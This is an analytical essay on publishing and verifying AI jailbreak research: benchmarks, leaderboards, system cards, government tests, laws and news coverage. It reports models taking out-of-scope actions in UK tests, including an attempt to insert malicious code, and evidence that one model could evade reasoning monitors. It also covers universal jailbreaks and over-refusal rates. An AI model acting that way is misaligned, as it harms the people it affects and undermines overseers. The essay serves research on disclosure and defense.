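Some tests include questions that anyone can safely repeat. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 prompts in *FORTRESS* designed to get past safeguards on weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. In one pair, the first prompt is a request for a way to repeat a 1950 Boston robbery against modern security, and the second is a question about what happened in the robbery. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) uses the same design for 1,235 tasks in English and Korean.

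The harmless questions show how often a model refuses requests it should answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.8% of them and DeepSeek-R1 refused 0.6%. Anyone can check these figures without creating a hazardous output. The figures show when a model looks safe only because it refuses too much, but they can't confirm that a model answers the dangerous questions.

A researcher can demonstrate a jailbreak on a harmless question that the model normally refuses, which lets readers confirm that the technique defeats the model's refusal training. The same technique could fail on a dangerous question, however, because a classifier that detects biological weapons content might block that question but not the harmless one.

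Researchers can also publish a score in place of the answer. For each of their 500 prompts, Knight and colleagues wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained particular kinds of dangerous help. Three language models vote on each question, and the answer's risk score is the share of questions that get a majority of yes votes. Readers can inspect the questions and repeat the scoring on answers of their own. The models agreed with human judges in 89% of cases, which helps readers decide how far to trust them.

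The scores still don't show that the answers would work. Knight and colleagues say their human testers were experienced at attacking models but lacked the specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. A high score therefore means the answer contained what the questions covered, but a chemist might still find the instructions wrong. The judges in *ADVERSA* have another weakness. They were the same three models Owiredu-Ashley was testing, so each graded its own answers as well as the others'.

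### Private test sets

Knight and colleagues published only about half of their prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public ranking based on their work, uses about 1,010, including the 500 public ones. The researchers kept the rest private to prevent data contamination, which happens when test questions enter a model's training data. A model might then learn to refuse those particular prompts without becoming any safer.

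Keeping half private therefore did not hide the most hazardous material. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that even the public prompts may help people misuse models, but they thought defenders needed those prompts. Before the release, they gave their findings and data to the companies whose models they had tested.

Readers can look for contamination by comparing models' scores on the public and private halves. The paper gives scores for the public half, and the ranking gives scores for both halves together. All 13 models with exact scores in both places have a slightly lower risk score on the combined set than on the public half. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 78.05 on the public half and 74.39 overall, which implies about 71 on the private half if the overall figure is a simple average. Developers built these models before the prompts became public, so the comparison provides a baseline.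 If a newer model looked much safer on the public half than on the private half, its developer might have trained it on the published prompts.

To make this comparison for a newer model, readers have to test it on the public half themselves. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* packages the 500 public prompts as a ready-made test. Outsiders cannot check whether the private half's prompts are well written or its scores are right.

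### Counting jailbreaks without printing them

FAR.AI's leaderboard reports how many universal jailbreaks its testers found and how much it cost to find them. The totals for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combine two kinds of search:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |
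| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Readers can check some of this without seeing an attack. Timm and colleagues calculate margins of error with a standard formula, the Wilson interval. The resulting range for the share of random attacks that work as universal jailbreaks is about 5% to 8% for Grok and about 1% to 3% for Gemini. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

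By the same formula, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.38%. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 basic techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 380,000 of those combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. This is also why the last column gives only a minimum cost.

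The costs depend on FAR.AI's own tools. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that the costs measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it, and that it deliberately withheld some attacks. Another team could assemble its own random attacks from the published description and see whether it got similar rates. Repeating the expert-guided search would be harder, because it depends on which combinations FAR.AI's experts chose.

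Readers can also use counts to track a company's progress. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the next version, Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains.

Timm and colleagues are less cautious about classes of technique, charting which ones raise the success rate most and how well each carries over to other models and domains. Developers can use this to set priorities, but attackers can also use it to decide where to start. Maple and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling their results. FAR.AI's choice is easier to defend because most of the techniques came from public sources and other developers already know how to block them.

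### How often researchers tell developers

The closest counts come from related research. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers, collected in June 2026, on AI agents that break into computer systems. In nine of the papers, researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product that isn't worth reporting.

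Only four of the 54 papers in the audit restricted access or withheld their code on security grounds. Another 21 came with public code, six printed offensive prompts without the full code, and the other 23 didn't indicate whether the code was available.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language technology. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics. In computer security generally, *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities.

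These figures are hard to compare. Many papers in the larger sample had no vulnerability to disclose, and many in Lent and colleagues' sample attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves. Researchers may also have contacted a developer without mentioning it in the paper. Happe and Cito's sample of nine papers is small but the most relevant, because each paper involved a bypass that somebody could have reported.

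Authors who don't notify developers often argue, as Owiredu-Ashley did, that they found nothing new. *REPRO* similarly argues that its harmful requests come from public tests that developers already use, and that its ways of altering prompts come from earlier papers. Its authors intend to notify developers in future if they find previously unreported attack structures, which suggests they didn't notify them this time.

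Some researchers who report jailbreaks get little response. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sending OpenAI's support team a verbatim transcript of a jailbroken GPT-5.5. The support team thanked the researchers and said it had passed the findings on. The researchers also wrote to individuals whose addresses they found in Anthropic's papers, because they knew of no better channel. They received no meaningful feedback, but decided to withhold their findings for a time so that the companies could work on a fix.

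Researchers who notify developers about a jailbreak don't necessarily publish less about it. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its authors notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. They still gave other researchers a database of prompt templates, although disclosure was still under way when they submitted the paper.

### What conferences require

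Conferences can influence these decisions because researchers need their papers accepted. The table follows Happe and Cito's summary of the 2026 rules at six security conferences. "Conditional" means a conference encourages something or requires it only in some cases.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
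| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not listed | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All six reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules, which require authors to consider everyone the work affects, explain why they decided to go ahead, and list any risks they haven't reduced.

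Some conferences ask for coordinated disclosure when researchers find a vulnerability, but authors who regard their jailbreak as a variation on a known weakness may decide that the rule doesn't apply. None of the conference requirements that Happe and Cito summarize covers which prompts or outputs to redact. They expect that authors will be able to satisfy most of the requirements by describing possible harms without preventing them. They want conferences to ask explicitly what authors will release and how defenders can protect themselves.

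Happe and Cito draw on an earlier audit of broader-impact statements for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and conclude that a norm doesn't by itself make researchers deal with harm. The main conferences on language technology expect authors to follow the ACM Code of Ethics, but, as Lent and colleagues point out, a general code can't settle every case.

### Can readers trust a withheld result?

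The main objection to withholding prompts and outputs is that other researchers can't reproduce the result, so exaggeration may go unnoticed. Researchers may exaggerate without committing fraud, by picking their most alarming example, stopping tests after a lucky run, or counting an answer as harmful when the model has made up the details. Knight and colleagues warn that tests sometimes record a successful jailbreak when the answer contains fictional locations or instructions that wouldn't work.

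Readers can catch some exaggeration without seeing the prompts if the paper describes the test conditions. *ADVERSA* reports that 4 of 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. With only 15 conversations, one for each combination of model and task, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%, even if the conversations were a fair sample, and publishing the four successful prompts would not narrow that range. Owiredu-Ashley says that none of his percentages is a stable property of a model.

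Publishing every prompt and output doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts already circulating. A published prompt may fail on a hosted chatbot a year later even if the original claim was true. The objection that withholding prompts prevents replication is stronger for open-weight models, since a published prompt keeps working on them and anyone can test it for years.

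Missing evidence is common in this field even when safety isn't the reason. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the papers they surveyed had no usable code, counting broken links and empty folders as unusable. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of methodological mistakes in language-model security research, doesn't identify which papers made which mistakes, to spare colleagues' reputations, so readers can't check its judgements paper by paper. Happe and Cito, by contrast, published their verdict on each of the 54 papers.

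So readers should give a withheld result less weight than one they can test, but they needn't dismiss it. Researchers can make it more credible in several ways.

#### Independent replication

A second team can test a jailbreak claim without the original prompts. It uses the same model version, questions and general class of technique, but writes its own prompts and has the answers scored by people who don't know the first team's results. A similar success rate makes the first team's claim much more believable, and neither team has to publish its prompts.

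A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the second team may have written worse prompts or the developer may have already fixed the flaw. The second team should start during the embargo, before the fix. This means one more group learns about the jailbreak early, though without seeing the prompt.

Public test questions make replication easier. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models with 180 prompts from Knight and colleagues' set and 200 new ones. Attack success rates ranged from 2% to 96% across the models. This supports Knight and colleagues' finding that models differ enormously, but it doesn't reproduce their scores, because the second study used its own attack methods.

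#### Controlled access for a checker

The authors can also let an outside specialist see what they withheld. The specialist should choose a random sample of the records, since the authors might pick the most convincing ones. The specialist should then rerun the prompts, judge whether the answers are correct and dangerous, and publish the number checked and the number confirmed. Readers have to trust the specialist, so the report should name the specialist and disclose any payment from the authors or the developer.

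Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do this regularly, grading jailbreaks against a common standard and asking outside specialists to validate the answers. Once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed, they would have confidentiality agreements cover only full prompts and harmful outputs.

A developer could also confirm a result, but it may not want to. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A developer's public reaction can still be informative. Google had the full transcripts from FAR.AI's tests, and Rohin Shah publicly objected that the jailbreaks differed in severity but did not dispute that they worked.

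#### Publishing a hash

Authors can also use a cryptographic hash to prove later that they haven't changed the material they withheld. A hash is a short code that a public formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula always gives a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its code or to make a second file with the same code.

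For a jailbreak paper, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before testing, the authors write down their questions, scoring rules and planned number of attempts, and publish a hash of that plan.
2. After testing, they save each prompt and answer in a separate file and add a long, secret random number to each one.
3. They calculate a hash for every file, put these in a list, and print a hash of the whole list in the paper.
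4. A checker asks for the list and a random sample of the files, and the authors provide them under controlled access.
5. The checker recalculates the hashes. If they match, the authors haven't altered those files since the paper appeared.

Without the random numbers, someone who suspected what a short prompt said could hash thousands of possible wordings until one matched.

The hashes also stop authors from replacing weak records once they know which ones the checker wants. In the Model X example, the specialist judged 62 answers usable. If six of those were actually useless, a checker who examined 20 of the 62 at random would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one of the six. But that tester deleted most of the answers for safety, and a checker can't use the hash of a deleted file, so the check would have to happen before the deletion.

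A matching hash doesn't prove that the model ever gave the answer, because people can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one. It also doesn't prove that the answer was correct or that the authors kept a record of every failed attempt. They could publish hashes of several contradictory results and later reveal only the one that suited them. A hash shows that a file existed by a certain date only if someone else, such as a journal, recorded when the hash appeared.

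Other evidence can fill some of these gaps. For a hosted model, the developer can search its logs for the conversation, if it kept them and is willing to help. For an open-weight model, the checker can run the same version with the same prompt and settings to see whether it gives a similar answer.

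## What developers and governments publish

Outside testers usually have only the access to a model that its users have, while developers and sometimes government testers have much more. Nobody else can repeat the tests that rely on this greater access, so the public depends on what developers and governments choose to report.

### Two system cards

When a company releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model and what it found. Two cards from September 2026 cover some of the most capable models on the market. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives many figures for biological and cyber safeguards, while the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives judgements on both but no figures.

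#### Numbers

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biology category and 91.5% on cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59.0%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the prompts were meant to defeat the older models. Astra's scores are more informative, since half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

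Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who tried 20 such prompts would have an 83% chance that at least one worked, if each attempt were independent. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that protect the public product, so a real attacker would also have to get past those. The company also ran a stricter test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

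Some scores depend on how the company counts refusals. On a set of questions about the practical problems of making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But the model had refused many questions it might have been able to answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Publishing both figures shows readers that the model's ability lies somewhere in between. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a precaution.

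#### Judgements

OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability and "Critical", its top level, for cybersecurity. An internal safety group and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

Anthropic says in its summary that Opus 5.5 has capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It describes the cyber safeguards as about as robust as those on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, so readers have to know how robust the earlier safeguards were. OpenAI likewise calls the performance of one of its misuse monitors comparable to GPT-5.5's.

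Both companies also word their negative results carefully. Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". Critical is the highest level on Anthropic's draft severity scale, so the statement would still be true if Anthropic had found jailbreaks one level down. OpenAI reports that four private testing firms found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, which concern how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it weakens the model's performance. OpenAI doesn't say in the card what threshold it set or whether the firms found anything below it. A count of findings at each severity level would be more useful and would give an attacker very little information.

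Developers sometimes publish unflattering results about their own models. Anthropic reports that, in one set of coding and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 without its production safeguards refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

#### Omissions

OpenAI calls its account of the safeguards a public summary of a longer internal report. It explains some omissions but not others:

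| What the Astra card leaves out | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|
| Details of three biological and chemical attack scenarios used to test the safeguards | They may be information hazards; selected outsiders have seen them |
| The names of a browser and an operating system that Astra broke into, and how it did so | Some systems may still lack a patch |
| Other parts of the internal safeguards report | They are "not suitable for public disclosure", for example because attackers could use them |
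| How many new jailbreaks its own testers found, how serious they were, and how well the fixes worked | None |
| The names of the four private testing firms | None |

The second omission, the product names, is the easiest to defend. OpenAI reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a test build of the browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Readers can see how dangerous the model is without learning which browser to attack. Once users have installed the patches, the reason for withholding the names no longer applies, and OpenAI could publish them.

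The missing information about new jailbreaks is harder to justify. OpenAI says its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which made jailbreaks easier to find. It also reports that one part of the automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, but that figure doesn't show how much the search found.

#### Describing an output without printing it

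The Astra card shows a good way to report a hazardous output. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra that does not refuse harmful requests. One answer earned full marks in a test of evading DNA screening, the first SecureBio had seen do so. The card reports this result and adds that expert reviewers doubted the answer's efficiency and reliability, but it doesn't describe the method.

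SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* takes the same approach with an earlier model. It mentions that some answers contained potentially hazardous information, "such as analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations", but does not name the mutations. Even this kind of description carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it what a model is good at, but without it readers would have little idea what "potentially hazardous" meant.

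### Government test reports

The UK's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models and has no product to sell, but its August 2026 findings on GPT-5.6 Sol contain little about jailbreaks. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute examined 122 test runs on seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, across 10 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

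The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. The count therefore measures how the models behaved without those filters, not how hard the safeguards are to defeat. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) similarly explained that outside testers of its models sometimes lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do.

The institute's work on Sol's safeguards is less well documented. In a trade-press article, *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, Callahan (2026) says the institute found universal jailbreaks that enabled the model to develop exploits autonomously. This account is secondhand, but it is consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that testers had found a universal jailbreak in Sol.

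Companies have published some of the government's findings. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its model card that the institute had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours. The time a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak is particularly good to publish, because customers can compare it across models without it helping attackers reconstruct the technique.

The Astra card summarises a different test by the institute, on whether people could still monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Astra obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, and the institute concluded that the model has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The card also reports that the institute had not tested whether Astra actually does so and could not go deeper, because of a shortage of time rather than secrecy.

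### Who approves publication

A company decides what goes into its own system card and may also control what an outside evaluator can publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR.

METR had valuable access to a version of the model without its usual restrictions and to the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. Some review by the developer is reasonable in exchange, since an evaluator may not realise that a detail would help an attacker. But a legal or communications team is also likely to notice details that would embarrass the company, and readers of the approved post can't tell whether anyone asked for changes.

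METR deserves credit for describing this arrangement at the top of its report. A better agreement would let the company remove specific hazardous or confidential details within a fixed time, but not veto the conclusions. The evaluator could then state how many passages the company removed and why.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now limit this discretion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information, which they may include in a system card. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

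| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a company may cut from public documents | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
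| Whether it must explain the cut | Yes, as far as it safely can | Much the same as California | No general duty |
| Who gets the uncut version | Nobody automatically, but the company must keep it for five years | The company must keep it | The AI Office |

#### Which incidents count

California requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
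- a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York uses broadly the same categories. The EU code covers deaths; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model.

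The laws mostly deal with harm that has already happened, so a jailbreak that somebody finds and reports before it does harm fits none of these categories well. Even the Amazon finding that led to export controls on Fable 5 would probably not have triggered a report in California, because nobody had used the jailbreak to hurt anyone.

The EU code partly fills this gap. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models and must update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily meet that test. But the update would go to the regulator, and the public might never hear of it.

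#### What happens to a report

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a company can describe a hazardous output to officials without revealing it to anyone who files a request. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, but like the GAO's report, it will be of little use to customers.

The EU code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. A company that sees no such need could publish very little and still follow the code.

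### Incident databases

Public databases collect cases that companies may never report to a government. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, gives each case a number, a date and a short description. It lists the alleged developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed, and it attaches the news reports the entry relies on.

This format can record a hazardous output without copying it. An entry on the invented Model X jailbreak might read, "In [month and year], testers got Model X to give usable answers about a type of weapon." It would also name the developer and link to the public report. The entry would leave out the prompt and the answers, but researchers could still count the case and compare it with others.

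The database's weak point is that it keeps the text of news articles, so if a reporter prints hazardous details, the archive may preserve them after the newspaper has corrected its own page. The OECD's AI incidents monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, also depends on journalists' restraint. An editor who finds hazardous details in a source can summarise it and leave its text out of the archive.

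Reliance on the news also affects the statistics, because a jailbreak that a developer fixes quietly never becomes an entry, while a dramatic claim with little evidence may generate dozens of articles. A rise in entries may therefore mean that journalists are paying more attention rather than that models have become less safe.

### Whom a redaction protects

A company that removes a paragraph about a failed safeguard can truthfully say that the details would help attackers. The cut may also spare it bad publicity, a fall in sales or a lawsuit. Often both are true, and readers can't tell the company's motive from the omission alone.

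One test of a redaction is what an attacker could do with the missing information. By this test, a company can justify withholding the name of an unpatched browser, but not the number of jailbreaks it found last month. Trade secrets are an intermediate case, because a classifier's design may be useful to both competitors and attackers.

A company can disclose a damaging fact without creating a hazard, as Anthropic did in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap had closed by the time Anthropic published the report, so attackers could not exploit the disclosure.

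But the problem had ended four months earlier, and most news coverage of the report focused on Anthropic's view of a different risk. Readers can miss a fact in a long document even when it isn't redacted. The report does have a section on the scope of its redactions, which gives readers a place to start.

Several checks would make self-serving cuts harder:

- **An explanation of every cut.** California requires companies to describe the nature of a redaction and justify it, unless doing so would itself reveal too much. "Public safety" alone is a poor explanation. "We removed two prompts that still work on other models" is much better and reveals little.
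- **An uncut copy for the regulator.** The EU code requires this, with an exception for national security law. Signatories must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. California's attorney general could presumably demand the uncut text in an investigation, but nobody has to send it to officials beforehand.
- **An independent reader.** An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this. The final law only makes large developers say how far they involved outside evaluators. The EU code expects outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy promises some outside reviewers an uncut or nearly uncut copy of its risk reports, but this is a voluntary commitment that the company can change.
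- **A penalty for misleading the public.** California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, though a public finding that one of them had lied could cost it much more.

An unredacted copy helps only if the regulator has specialists in biology or computer security who can judge the samples. The regulator would also have to store the samples as carefully as the company does.

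Employees may be the only people who know that a company has cut something for the wrong reason. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing safety risks if they report serious concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist, although the press sometimes obtains such material anyway, as the Wall Street Journal did with OpenAI's internal findings.

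## How journalists report hazardous outputs

Unlike testers in a biology bounty, journalists can publish what they learn about a chatbot without its developer's consent. They also have far more readers than a research paper, and those readers probably include more people who would misuse a detail. A newspaper may therefore have to leave out something that a conference paper could safely include.

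Three American newsrooms faced this choice between October 2025 and July 2026. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) gives the results of jailbreak tests that NBC's own journalists ran. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) draws on transcripts that scientists shared of their conversations with chatbots. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal revealed what members of the public had asked ChatGPT and how OpenAI had responded, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) and other outlets.

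| Step | NBC News | The New York Times | The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the output | Its own tests with one jailbreak prompt | More than a dozen transcripts from scientists, and a few tests of its own | Users' exchanges with ChatGPT |
| Have experts judge it | One researcher read 10 answers | Seven experts read the transcripts | Experts in biology and terrorism read the exchanges |
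| Notify the company | Sent its findings to OpenAI | Asked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the chats | Asked OpenAI, which had already suspended the accounts |
| Withhold details | The prompt and the instructions | One pathogen's name, other specifics of that plan, and the instructions | The instructions, to judge by other outlets' accounts |
| Publish | Success rates by model, subjects of the answers | Subjects, short quotations, experts' opinions | Subjects, OpenAI's risk rating and its handling of the users |

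### Obtaining the output

NBC News combined one simple prompt with requests that OpenAI's models would normally refuse. It collected hundreds of answers from the models, on subjects from homemade explosives to nuclear weapons.

| Model | How people could use it | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | An older option in ChatGPT | 93% |
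| GPT-5-mini | In ChatGPT, after a user reached the limit on GPT-5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5's result is only partly reassuring. Twenty refusals in 20 tests are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%, by the Wilson formula. ChatGPT also moved people to GPT-5-mini after a certain number of messages, so someone who had chosen the flagship could end up with a much weaker model. If attempts were independent, four tries on GPT-5-mini would give a 93% chance of at least one answer, the same as o4-mini's rate for a single try. NBC doesn't give the number of tests behind o4-mini's 93% or GPT-5-mini's 49%.

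NBC also tried the prompt on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. All of them refused, but a different prompt might have worked on any of them.

It is unclear whether the prompt was already public. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* describes it as publicly documented, but NBC News reports only that people have publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks, and calls this one a method NBC found. Reprinting a widely circulated prompt would add less risk than revealing a new one.

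The New York Times got most of its material from scientists who test chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. It gave him a plan for an attack with a modified pathogen. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the newspaper conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others that he thought too dangerous to share. An anonymous scientist had obtained 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus from a Google research tool.

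Such transcripts can't show how often a chatbot fails, because readers don't know how many conversations the scientists had before they picked these. Experts also know what to ask, so they may get more out of a chatbot than an amateur would. Relman's experience is some evidence against that explanation, because the chatbot chilled him by answering questions he hadn't thought to ask.

The Journal's investigation concerned ordinary users. Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. They may not all have used jailbreaks. Herald Business reports that OpenAI had found its refusal rules could fail during long conversations.

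No outside tester could have produced this evidence, which shows both that people ask for such help and that the model sometimes gives it. It is much weaker evidence of what the users intended, because a would-be poisoner can look just like a novelist or a hobbyist testing the safeguards. CybersecAsia gives the same caveat about similar requests to other companies' chatbots.

### Having experts judge it

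Reporters can rarely tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and they can't safely test them. NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to read ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources, and that the instructions as a whole were unlikely to work. NBC deserves credit for printing her assessment, because it makes the headline figure less alarming. That figure, 97.2%, counts answers the models gave, whether or not the instructions would have worked.

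However, ten answers are a small sample, and NBC doesn't explain how it chose them. If one answer in 20 had been fully workable, a random sample of ten would have included none of them about 60% of the time.

The experts who spoke to The New York Times worried less about novices than about people with some training. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that experienced attackers have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it, and that logistical advice could help them refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but was concerned about skilled users. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, language models gave novices little or no help, but the trial included no skilled biologists, so it doesn't show whether the models would help them.

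The Journal's reviewers were more alarmed. They judged some of ChatGPT's answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to understand, according to Herald Business. But someone who understands the instructions may still be unable to carry them out, for the reasons Palacios gave.

An answer can become more hazardous when an expert publicly confirms it. NBC avoided this by reporting Batalis's view of the ten answers as a group. The Times was less careful and printed an idea right next to Kuhn's opinion that this kind of advice would be useful.

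### Notifying the company

NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited vulnerability reports in August 2025. The incident record is dated 10 October, so OpenAI had at most about ten weeks to act on them. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates OpenAI's usage policies and that the company constantly refines its models. When the story ran, OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the vulnerability in several of those models. More time might have helped with the two models in ChatGPT, but not with the open-weight ones.

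A journalist's request for comment can also get an answer when a researcher's report has failed to, as the BBC's did with Moonshot.

All three companies told The New York Times that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biology experts had found Esvelt's Gemini chats harmless and the information in them public. It also said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need to act.

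The Times checked some of these assurances itself. When its reporters asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, the model refused but suggested switching to an older version. The older model described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage. Sanderford said Anthropic had designed Claude to suggest the switch because older models were less likely to give harmful information.

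Contacting the company served a different purpose for the Journal, because OpenAI already knew about the exchanges. It had suspended the accounts but had not told the authorities, and US law did not require it to. Newsit's Greek report *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it alerts the authorities only when it finds an immediate and credible danger to others. OpenAI also said that its safety measures had become much stronger.

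### Deciding what to print

The Society of Professional Journalists, a US association, tells journalists in its *Code of Ethics* (2014) to weigh "the public's need for information against potential harm or discomfort". Curiosity alone doesn't establish that need. Lawmakers, for example, may need to know that a company hasn't disclosed dangerous incidents, but they don't need the hazardous instructions an AI produced.

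Another rule in the code favors disclosure. Journalists should give readers access to source material "when it is relevant and appropriate", which for a leaked contract might mean posting the whole document. In a jailbreak story, the source material is the hazardous output, so an editor can reasonably decide that posting it is not appropriate. The editor then has to offer other evidence, such as an expert's assessment or a count of successful tests.

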